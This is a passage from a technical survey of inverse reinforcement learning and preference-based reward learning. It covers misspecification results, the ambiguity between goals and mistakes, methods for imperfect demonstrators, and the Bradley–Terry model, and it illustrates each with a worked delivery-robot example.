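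| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy demonstrators with any α |

The Boltzmann model therefore meets the weaker standard even if the demonstrator's errors don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. A habit such as preferring the plaza violates this condition.

A wrong β is harmless in these theorems because it multiplies every reward by the same number. The operator with occasional accidents had a β of 7.6, so a program that assumes a β of 1 could fit her behaviour with a penalty of 15 and a door reward of 76, which leaves every comparison between routes unchanged. The earlier calculation held the door's reward at 10, so the whole error went into the penalty, which came out as 3.9. That error is harmless on the original map, but after the roadworks it would keep the robot on the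 streets when the plaza is better.

Errors in the assumed discount factor can do far more damage. Suppose someone can walk from a depot to a door either directly or through a kiosk. Potential shaping can turn any reward function into a second one by adding 900 for entering the kiosk and subtracting 1,000 for going from there to the door. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, these changes cancel, and she behaves the same under both functions. With a discount factor of 0.89, they add 10 to the value of the detour, and larger changes would add more, without limit. A program that assumes 0.89 receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which can't be right for both.

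In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, causes this problem for all three standard models in any environment where actions make a difference. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within less than 0.5 of the true one. The all-zero reward is also 0.5 away from any reward that distinguishes between policies, so the worst case is at least as bad as learning nothing. A year earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

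The same holds for errors about the dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Suppose that on a slippery grid, a step to the right goes straight, veers up or veers down with equal chance, and steps in other directions veer in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for veering right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left, so they produce the same behaviour. But if the program assumes that nobody slips, the first function favours moving right and the second favours moving left. The theorem also applies to people with false beliefs, because they plan with dynamics that differ from those the program assumes.

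Skalse and Abate found a related weakness when the observed policy differs slightly from the demonstrator's actual policy, as it will with noisy sensors or few recordings. If two routes differ in value by only 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the better one on 50.25 per cent of trips. A tiny error in measuring that percentage can reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of troublesome rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the delivery example, where the door's reward is known and only the penalty is uncertain, a program that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would estimate a true penalty of 2 as about 2.14. The damage in the kiosk example comes from rewards in the hundreds that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but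 designers then have to be sure that the restricted set contains the true reward.

### Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program can't learn the behavioural model and the reward together by choosing the simplest explanation of what it observes, unless it is given further assumptions.

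They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy. Every possible reward fits with some planner, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So even a complete record of what the operator would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward. Observing her in several environments, which narrowed down the plaza penalty earlier, doesn't solve this. Whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward that fits the data makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible.

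Here are some explanations of an operator who always takes the streets:

- She dislikes the plaza, wants to reach the door and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and simply acts this way.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and each one earns her a reward of 1.
- She loves the plaza, hates the door and always does the opposite of what would serve her.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Adding "she wants nothing" or "she wants to do what she does" to that description takes only a few more lines, so these explanations are close to the simplest possible. The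 explanation that makes the operator perverse is about as simple as the one that makes her sensible, because it differs only by a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

They also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is considerably longer than the simplest ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about risky choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

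The argument about minus signs shows a serious problem even without the conjecture, because a program that can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite is useless. The argument does depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, because designing one would require already knowing the right explanation.

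### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences, since people do it all the time and often agree. People must therefore share what the two call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better cards. An onlooker could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

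Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases using a few such assumptions. They simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had non-zero rewards. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for twelve types in all. The researchers assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way on every grid, and trained a neural network to learn how it turned rewards into actions. In one version, the network first trained on 7,000 grids with known rewards. In another, it had no known rewards and was first trained to imitate an optimal planner.

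| What the program assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned both together with no such start | 2.6% |

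As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, the program learned almost nothing useful without an assumption that people are roughly competent (last row). The averages also don't show how much the program's performance depends on assuming the right kind of noise. When the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the program earned 8.5 per cent of the maximum reward if it assumed she was optimal and 90.7 per cent if it assumed Boltzmann noise.

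Learning the planner reduced performance, however, because the neural network planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. The exact planner also did better with every biased demonstrator who acted without noise, even though it did not account for the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works in these grids because a biased demonstrator still tends to end up at the best square, and the program only needs to find that square. These biases therefore interfered fairly little with inferring the reward, and better neural planners might change the comparison.

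Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a program could learn if it knew the demonstrator's bias exactly. They started from the rule that a rational planner uses to value each state,

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)],

and changed one part at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the probabilities of the next states gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Lowering γ or cutting off the calculation after a few steps gives short-sightedness. They then simulated demonstrators in twenty small random environments and calculated how much probability the program should give to the true reward, out of 64 candidates.

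For seven of the eight types of irrationality, at least one setting revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, although the researchers had expected rational demonstrators to be the most informative. The exception was a bias that exaggerates losses relative to gains. The comparison somewhat favours irrationality because it uses the best setting of each type, and many extreme settings were less informative.

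A driving simulation shows how irrationality can make a reward easier to infer. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about which of four possible rewards she has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merge otherwise. The program typically assigned a probability of about one half to the short-sighted driver's true reward, compared with a quarter from guessing.

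The benefit disappears if the program has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematically biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, its estimates could be worse than if it had used no demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The program infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more.

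But even an approximately correct model of the bias often gave better estimates than assuming Boltzmann noise, such as when the model specified the type of bias but not its strength, or substituted one form of short-sightedness for another. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since the experimenters specified the kind of bias in advance. With real people, that information would have to come from psychological research or from tasks where their goals are already known. Chan and colleagues also tested only simulated demonstrators with one bias each.

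## Inverse reinforcement learning methods that allow for imperfect demonstrators

IRL doesn't have to assume that demonstrators are optimal, and a policy trained on an inferred reward can outperform the person who gave the demonstrations. The delivery robot outperformed its operator, who took the streets on 70 per cent of trips, by taking them every time. To get this improvement, designers have to add information to the demonstrations, such as a model of the errors, a list of desirable features, labels for failed attempts, or an estimate of how far each demonstrator falls short. The value of these methods therefore depends on whether that information is available.

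### Removing random errors

The Bayesian method of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treats both the reward and the demonstrator's inverse temperature β as unknown. It repeatedly draws a reward and a β from its prior, computes the Boltzmann-rational policy they imply, and tends to keep the pairs that make the demonstration more probable. After 10,000 draws, it estimates the reward from the pairs it kept and computes a greedy policy, which always takes the best action under that estimate.

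The learned policy outperformed the simulated demonstrators even when they were already close to optimal, while three earlier IRL methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. Policies that kept some randomness generally did worse than greedy ones, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing the demonstrator's random errors. Greedy policies would not correct a habit that makes the worse action more common.

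### Knowing which features are good

Apprenticeship learning matches the expert's feature counts, so its policy does about as badly as a bad expert. Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the designers know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters. They set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights w, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. The value of the game is

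v* = max over policies of min over w of w · (μ − μ_E),

where μ lists the discounted feature counts of the learner's policy, μ_E lists the expert's, and bad features count negatively. Since v* is never below zero, the learned policy earns at least as much as the expert, apart from a small approximation error. It earns at least v* more if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot crosses the plaza but stops there for one step. Her discounted counts are 1.9 for the plaza and 0.81 for the door, while crossing without stopping gives 1 and 0.9. Crossing without stopping is better on both features, so it beats her route whatever the weights are, and v* is 0.09. Taking the streets reduces the plaza count to 0 but also reduces the door count to 0.729, so it does worse than her route if the opponent puts all the weight on the door. Knowing the signs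 of the weights is enough to rule out the stop, but not to decide how much delay to accept to avoid the plaza.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both figures, while the new method learned to drive at medium speed without collisions or off-road events. For an expert who drove fast and ignored collisions, the new method kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. However, it also learned to drive at medium speed without collisions or off-road events when it had no expert. The improvement on the slow driver therefore seems to have come from the signs of the features, and the demonstrations seem to have added little or nothing.

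If designers don't know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, they can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, so the method goes back to copying the expert. The same happens if each state has its own feature, because no policy can spend more time than the expert in every state. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method with such features, it tracked their demonstrators closely but never beat them. The features are probably the reason, although the researchers suggested that planning for the worst case had made the method too conservative.

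### Learning from labelled failures

People often produce failed attempts while learning a task, and it may be easier to fail on purpose than to succeed. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum-entropy IRL to use both kinds of attempt. Their program matches the feature counts of the successes while moving away from those of the failures. Each feature's weight is the sum of two parts. The program adjusts the first part until its policy matches the successes, and sets the second to

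(count under the current policy − count in the failures) / λ.

The number λ starts high, so that the failures hardly matter at first, and then falls.

Suppose the successful deliveries use the streets and the failed ones cross the plaza. A policy that matches the successes has a plaza count of 0, compared with 1 in the failures, so the second part lowers the plaza's weight by 1/λ. The policy's door count is 0.729, compared with 0.9 in the failures, so the door's weight falls by only 0.171/λ, which the first part can offset. The program can thus learn from a failed trip without treating every feature of it as bad.

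Shiarlis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated navigation task in which a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Given successes and failures from five starting states each, the method learned a better policy than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, whether the failures showed only collisions or also showed the robot reaching the target. It also did better when the successes showed only how to reach the target, so only the failures gave evidence about collisions. When the failures showed only collisions, the advantage remained even with successes from 2,000 starting states.

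They also recorded 47 trips in which an expert steered a real robot towards a person, and 59 simulated trips in which the driver deliberately broke social norms. Since nobody knew the true reward, they fitted one reward to each set, treated these rewards as the true ones, and used them to generate new demonstrations. This is a weaker test than learning directly from the human trips, because the new demonstrations followed the maximum-entropy model exactly. The method also needs some successful demonstrations to match, and someone to label each attempt as a success or a failure.

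### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people demonstrate a task, a program can try to infer who is more skilled instead of asking for labels. An early example is *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020). Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i an inverse temperature βᵢ and a personal bias bᵢ. The demonstrator acts on the feature weights θ + bᵢ, where θ represents the true reward that everyone shares. The program fits all these quantities together, and changes θ in the direction

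Σ βᵢ × (counts in i's demonstrations − counts the model predicts for i).

People who act more consistently therefore have more influence on the shared reward.

But people can make the same mistake consistently, and the bias terms can't fully correct for this, because the probability of the demonstrations depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + bᵢ). If two operators act as though the plaza penalty were 3 and 5, a shared penalty of 4 with biases of −1 and 1 fits exactly as well as a shared penalty of 2 with biases of 1 and 3. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several that maximise the likelihood. Choosing among them requires a further assumption, such as that biases are small or cancel out, and that assumption fails when all the demonstrators share a habit.

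In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider data in which most of the actions may be bad. Their method belongs to imitation learning, which aims to learn a good policy rather than the true reward. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and the method uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate their proportions and the probability that each action is optimal. It then trains a policy with a reward that rises with this probability.

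In simulated control tasks, the policies performed about as well as ones trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when just 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy. But the demonstrations don't show which of the two behaviours is the good one, because swapping the labels explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about a few examples, and say that one can be enough. This is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing what someone wants from its opposite, but it relies on information from outside the demonstrations.

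### Suboptimal experts alongside an optimal one

Limits on how much demonstrators lose can help narrow down the reward, even without a model of their errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a program that is given demonstrations from an optimal expert and several weaker ones, along with the most that each weaker expert can lose compared with the optimal one. In the delivery example, with the door's reward fixed at 10, an optimal operator who takes the streets shows that the plaza penalty p is at least 1.71 but gives no upper limit. If a second operator always crosses the plaza and loses at most 0.5 by doing so, then 7.29 − (9 − p) ≤ 0.5, so p is at most 2.21.

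The weaker experts limit how bad the actions that the optimal expert avoids can be. If an expert loses at most ξ compared with the optimal expert, visits a state n times on average after discounting, and takes action a there with probability q, then that action's shortfall is at most ξ/(nq). With ξ = 0.5 and n = 1, the limit is 0.5 if the expert always takes the action and 5 if the expert takes it one time in ten. An expert adds nothing if they behave just like the optimal one or if their bound is too loose.

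Using this extra information also takes more data. Poiani and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, estimating the feasible set with weaker experts is at least as hard as with the optimal expert alone. It can be much harder if the weaker experts rarely choose some actions.

### Bounds without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They start with K demonstrators and a declared bound εₖ on how far each falls short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if it keeps every demonstrator within her bound:

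best return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ for every k.

The best return depends on the reward, so this condition doesn't look linear at first. To make it linear, they introduce a number v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The first line makes v(s) at least as large as the best return from s. In the second line, s₀ is the starting state and dₖ lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair. The factor 1 − γ puts the best return on the same scale as r · dₖ, demonstrator k's average reward. The constraints are all linear in r and v, so a linear programme can search the set of rewards that satisfy them.

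Suppose one delivery operator takes the streets on 80 per cent of trips and has a declared bound of 0.1, in the units of the delivery returns. If the streets are better, her trips through the plaza lower her average return by 0.2(p − 1.71), so the penalty p is at most 2.21. If the plaza is better, her street trips lower it by 0.8(1.71 − p), so p is at least 1.585. A second operator takes the streets on 30 per cent of trips and has a bound of 0.25, which puts p between about 0.88 and 2.07. The two ranges overlap between 1.585 and 2.07. This interval contains the true penalty of 2, although neither operator is optimal and the second usually takes the worse route.

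Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's loss under some previously feasible reward exceeds her bound. This is more likely if she visits states or takes actions that no other demonstrator has shown.

### Two recovery guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would have under any feasible reward. In the delivery example this is 0.125, which is how much better the plaza route would be than the streets if the penalty were 1.585. Both of their guarantees assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward the method is trying to recover.

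The guarantee based on closeness applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If d is the average behaviour, ε the average bound and d* the optimal behaviour, then

error ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the differences in time spent on each state and action. The designers can use whichever weights give the smallest total. If the differences add up to 0.06 and the average bound is 0.02, the error is at most 0.08.

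The guarantee based on coverage needs no near-optimal demonstrator, alone or on average. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. There must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, that meet two conditions. Under r′, the demonstrator's loss must be within δ of her bound. And changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises hers. Her loss under r̃ is the sum of three terms:

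(optimal policy's loss under r̃) + (how much more the optimal policy gains from the change) + (her loss under r′).

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum exceeds εₖ, so her constraint excludes r̃. If every such reward has a demonstrator whose constraint excludes it, the error is at most δ.

A group of specialists can meet these conditions even if each of them is poor at most of the task. But the bounds must be tight as well as true, because a loose bound would fail to rule out r̃. Designers also can't check the conditions from the demonstrations alone, because the conditions refer to the optimal policy, which nobody has demonstrated.

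### Where maximum-entropy and ranking methods can fail

Kim and colleagues also proved that the error of two other kinds of estimator can stay constant on data where the closeness guarantee makes the error of their feasible-set method as small as desired. Their example for maximum-entropy IRL has two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and has a small bound, while many others always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, the largest possible loss. A bound of 1 rules out no rewards, so the feasible-set method in effect ignores those demonstrators. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators, and with enough bad ones it gives the worse action the higher reward.

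The proof requires each demonstrator's inverse temperature to be above zero and sets it in advance, using only her bound. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover methods that estimate skill from the data, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

The ranking example concerns T-REX and D-REX, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to ranked demonstrations. One demonstrator takes the best of three actions, two middling ones nearly always take the second action, and a bad one takes the third. The rankings put each of the first three above the bad one. Two of the three comparisons favour the second action, so the fitted reward gives it 1 and the best action 0.

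This example is rather unfair to ranking because it leaves out any comparison between the optimal demonstrator and the middling ones. Adding just one would make the best action score highest. The feasible-set method, by contrast, receives a bound of zero for the optimal demonstrator, which identifies her as optimal. The proof shows that incomplete rankings can mislead, but not that rankings usually do worse than bounds.

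### Grid-world and language-model experiments

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that lead to other squares. In one case, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other case, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The scores below are averages over 20 random maps. They measure how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, so lower is better.

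| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

None of the specialists came close to optimal behaviour, and adding more of them barely improved maximum-entropy IRL. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of these results, saying that it did worse than both other methods and needed an ordering that the specialists don't have.

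The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 problems, the model had to score a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five, averaging 70.2 per cent. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

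These are large differences, but the bounds may not account for all of them. To choose one reward from the feasible set, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they assume is much worse. The maximum-entropy method had no such baseline. In the language-model experiment, the baseline answers replaced every tool name with "unknown", which is the same mistake that the demonstrators made. The program could therefore use the baseline to identify which part of the demonstrations to discount. Both experiments also used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, even when their skills differed widely, so the results don't show how much accurate individual bounds would help.

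### Who supplies the bounds

Setting a bound requires an absolute judgement of quality. To say that an operator falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible return, someone needs an idea of that return and of the units. Kim and colleagues fix the units by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, so a designer who uses another scale has to convert the bounds. An observer might easily see that one operator is better than another without knowing how far either is from the best.

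Mistakes in the bounds can go unnoticed. The second delivery operator loses about 0.20 per trip. If someone declares a bound of 0.1 for her, the feasible penalties run from 1.585 to 1.85, which excludes the true value of 2. The two operators' constraints are still compatible, so the designers get no warning of the error. A bound of 1 would be safe, but it would allow penalties up to 3.14 and so add no information beyond the first operator's trips.

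When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring the constraints and the performance on validation data. But measuring that performance requires another way to recognise good behaviour, and designers who had a reliable one might not need to infer the reward from demonstrations. The researchers list the need for bounds as a limitation and call for more principled ways to choose them.

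Even perfect bounds allow a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, just as the all-zero reward does. The recovery guarantees allow it too, because the truly optimal policy loses nothing under it. Maximising the difference between the demonstrators and a bad baseline avoids choosing this reward if another feasible reward separates the two. Another remedy is to penalise actions that no demonstrator took.

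Kim and colleagues also show how to add comparisons between demonstrators. If demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by at least m, the reward must satisfy

r · (dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ m.

Any m above zero excludes the constant reward. But if people know only that i is better, not by how much, m could be arbitrarily small, so almost constant rewards remain feasible.

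## What comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave open

Kim and colleagues' method could not rule out nearly constant rewards when people knew only that one demonstrator was better than another, not by how much. Preference-based learning relies on the same kind of judgement. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model to infer something about the size of the difference from how often people choose one option over another.

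### From choices to probabilities

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's work of 1928, which dealt with chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. One way to derive it starts from the assumption that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the sums are consistent for every set of options only if each option has a number and the log-odds are the difference between two of these numbers. In reward learning, the number is the segment's return G:

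log [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)] = G(A) − G(B),

where A ≻ B means that the person prefers A. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / [exp G(A) + exp G(B)].

If A has a return of 2 and B has a return of 1, the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. For any other β, the model multiplies each return by β before exponentiating.

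Another derivation, which *Ludometrics* (2018) applies to players' skill in games, assumes that an option's apparent value varies randomly from one occasion to the next and that the option with the higher apparent value wins. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the random errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model if they follow a normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

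To fit a reward, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up how surprising each answer is under the current reward:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen segment ≻ rejected segment).

In the example, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31. If people choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is smallest when the returns differ by log(73/27), or about 1. If they choose A every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Maximum-entropy IRL had the same problem with an operator who always used the streets.

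Only differences between returns enter the formula. Suppose A and B are both five steps long and the program adds 3 to the reward for every step. The returns become 17 and 16, and the probability is still 73 per cent. (This assumes no discounting within a clip. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen during a clip.)

### Why the fit needs no planning

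When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison in which the person chose A over B changes each feature's weight in proportion to

[1 − P(A ≻ B)] × (count in A − count in B).

The program can count the features in both recordings and compute the probability from two sums. In maximum-entropy IRL, one of the two counts is a prediction from the current reward, so each time the reward changes, the program has to recompute how a person with that reward would behave.

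*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T-REX, treats reward learning from ranked trajectories as binary classification. T-REX learns to predict which of two trajectories ranks higher, without needing access to the environment. Planning errors, which held back the learned planners in Shah and colleagues' experiments, can't distort a reward fitted this way, but they can still affect the policy that the robot later trains on it.

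### How a comparison cuts the space of rewards

Let w be the list of feature weights and Φ the list of a segment's feature counts, so that its return is w · Φ. Someone who prefers A to B, and answers without error, must have weights that satisfy

w · (Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0.

With two features, every reward is a point on a plane, and the inequality holds on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface and the permitted side is called a half-space. The all-zero reward is at the origin, which lies on the boundary, so a single strict preference excludes it. A constant reward gives equally long segments the same return, so a strict preference between them excludes it too. But if the preferred segment is longer, a constant positive reward still fits the preference.

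Suppose the delivery robot can also wait where it is. As before, the streets earn 0.729d and the plaza route earns 0.9d − p, where d is the door's reward and p is the plaza penalty. Their true values are 10 and 2. Standing at the depot forever earns 0, and a trip along the streets with one wait earns 0.656d. The owner watches pairs of these trips and always picks the one with the higher return. The last column of the table shows the share of all possible weight directions that still fits the owner's answers.

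| The owner prefers | to | so | Share of rewards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| the streets | the plaza | p > 0.171d | 50% |
| the plaza | standing at the depot | p < 0.9d | 9% |
| the plaza | the streets with one wait | p < 0.244d | 1% |

If the program knows that the door is worth 10, these answers put the penalty between 1.71 and 2.44. In the earlier example, demonstrations gave that upper limit only when there were roadworks. A perfect demonstration on the original map shows that the streets are at least as good as every alternative, so d ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0.171d. About 22 per cent of the rewards meet both conditions, which set no upper limit on the penalty because the operator never has to choose between the plaza and a slow trip along the streets.

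Every boundary passes through the origin, so no number of these answers can fix the scale of the reward. An answer rules out every reward on one side of its boundary only if it is certain to be right. A Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 1 would choose the plaza over the streets 43 per cent of the time, and a program that treated that answer as certain would discard the true reward. The Bradley–Terry fit makes rewards that disagree with an answer less probable instead of impossible.

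### Do rankings reduce ambiguity more than demonstrations?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the D-REX paper, give three theoretical results in favour of rankings.

Proposition 1 is an example in which the expert's choice reveals little. Three actions lead to the best state, a bad state and a far worse one. A reward of 1 for the best state and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal but doesn't distinguish the bad state from the worst. If the expert's usual action later stops leading to the best state, a robot with this reward has no reason to avoid the worst one. A ranking of all three states forces the learned reward to separate them, but the gap between the bad and worst states can still be small. Rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 fit the ranking, and a robot trained on them would accept a substantial risk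 of the worst state for a small gain elsewhere.

Proposition 2 shows that the set of rewards that fit a complete ranking of all policies is never larger in volume than the set that fit an optimal policy. This is because the ranking includes every inequality that puts the best policy above the others, and adds the inequalities among those others. Since a complete ranking already identifies the best policy, the result is little help in deciding whether to collect rankings or demonstrations. People who rank a few poor trajectories supply much less information than a complete ranking does. If the owner had said only that the plaza beats standing at the depot, half of the rewards would remain, compared with 22 per cent after one perfect demonstration.

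Corollary 1 concerns speed. To remove x per cent of the volume of wrong rewards, it is enough to have

k = log₂ [1 / (1 − x/100)]

random half-spaces. For 99 per cent, k is 6.6, so about seven comparisons are enough. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions, which together mean that each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that remain. Seven halvings leave 1/128, or 0.8 per cent.

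The halving assumption is doubtful for rewards that resemble the true one. If a wrong reward's weights point at an angle θ from the true weights, a boundary in a random direction separates the two with probability θ/180°. The wrong reward therefore survives k correct answers with probability

(1 − θ/180°)ᵏ.

The chance that a candidate reward fits all seven answers is 1/128 if it lies at right angles to the true reward, and 48 per cent if it lies at 18 degrees. With only two features, all angles are equally common, and the average share of candidates left after k answers is 1/(k + 1). On average, seven comparisons then leave 12.5 per cent of the candidates, and removing 99 per cent takes 99 comparisons.

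The volume of candidate rewards that comparisons rule out is a poor measure of how much the program has learned. With a hundred features, nearly all wrong rewards lie close to right angles from the true one, so seven random comparisons remove about 99 per cent of the volume. But a typical remaining reward is still about 87 degrees from the true one.

Real comparisons aren't random half-spaces. Brown and colleagues call sampling those infeasible in practice, and D-REX instead generates ranked trajectories by adding noise to a cloned policy. Many comparisons are also redundant. Ten ranked trajectories make 45 pairs, but the nine inequalities between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 36. A program that chooses its questions well can do better than one that asks at random. The owner's three answers also did better than random comparisons, but whoever picked those questions knew roughly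 where the penalty was.

### What unlimited comparisons can determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains ambiguous about a reward when people answer every possible question an unlimited number of times. This depends on what people compare and whether they make mistakes. The results in the table are for a known β, and in every row the rewards for steps that can't occur in the compared trajectories also remain undetermined.

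| People compare | Their answers are | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Boltzmann-rational | Nothing else |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping, if every starting state has the same potential |
| Segments of any length | Free of error | Positive scaling, and in some environments much more |
| Whole trajectories from the start | Free of error | At least positive scaling and the same kind of shaping |
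| Gambles between whole trajectories | Free of error | Positive scaling and the same kind of shaping |

To prove the result in the top row, they compare a single step with an empty segment, which has a return of 0. The reward for the step is then

R = (1/β) log [P / (1 − P)],

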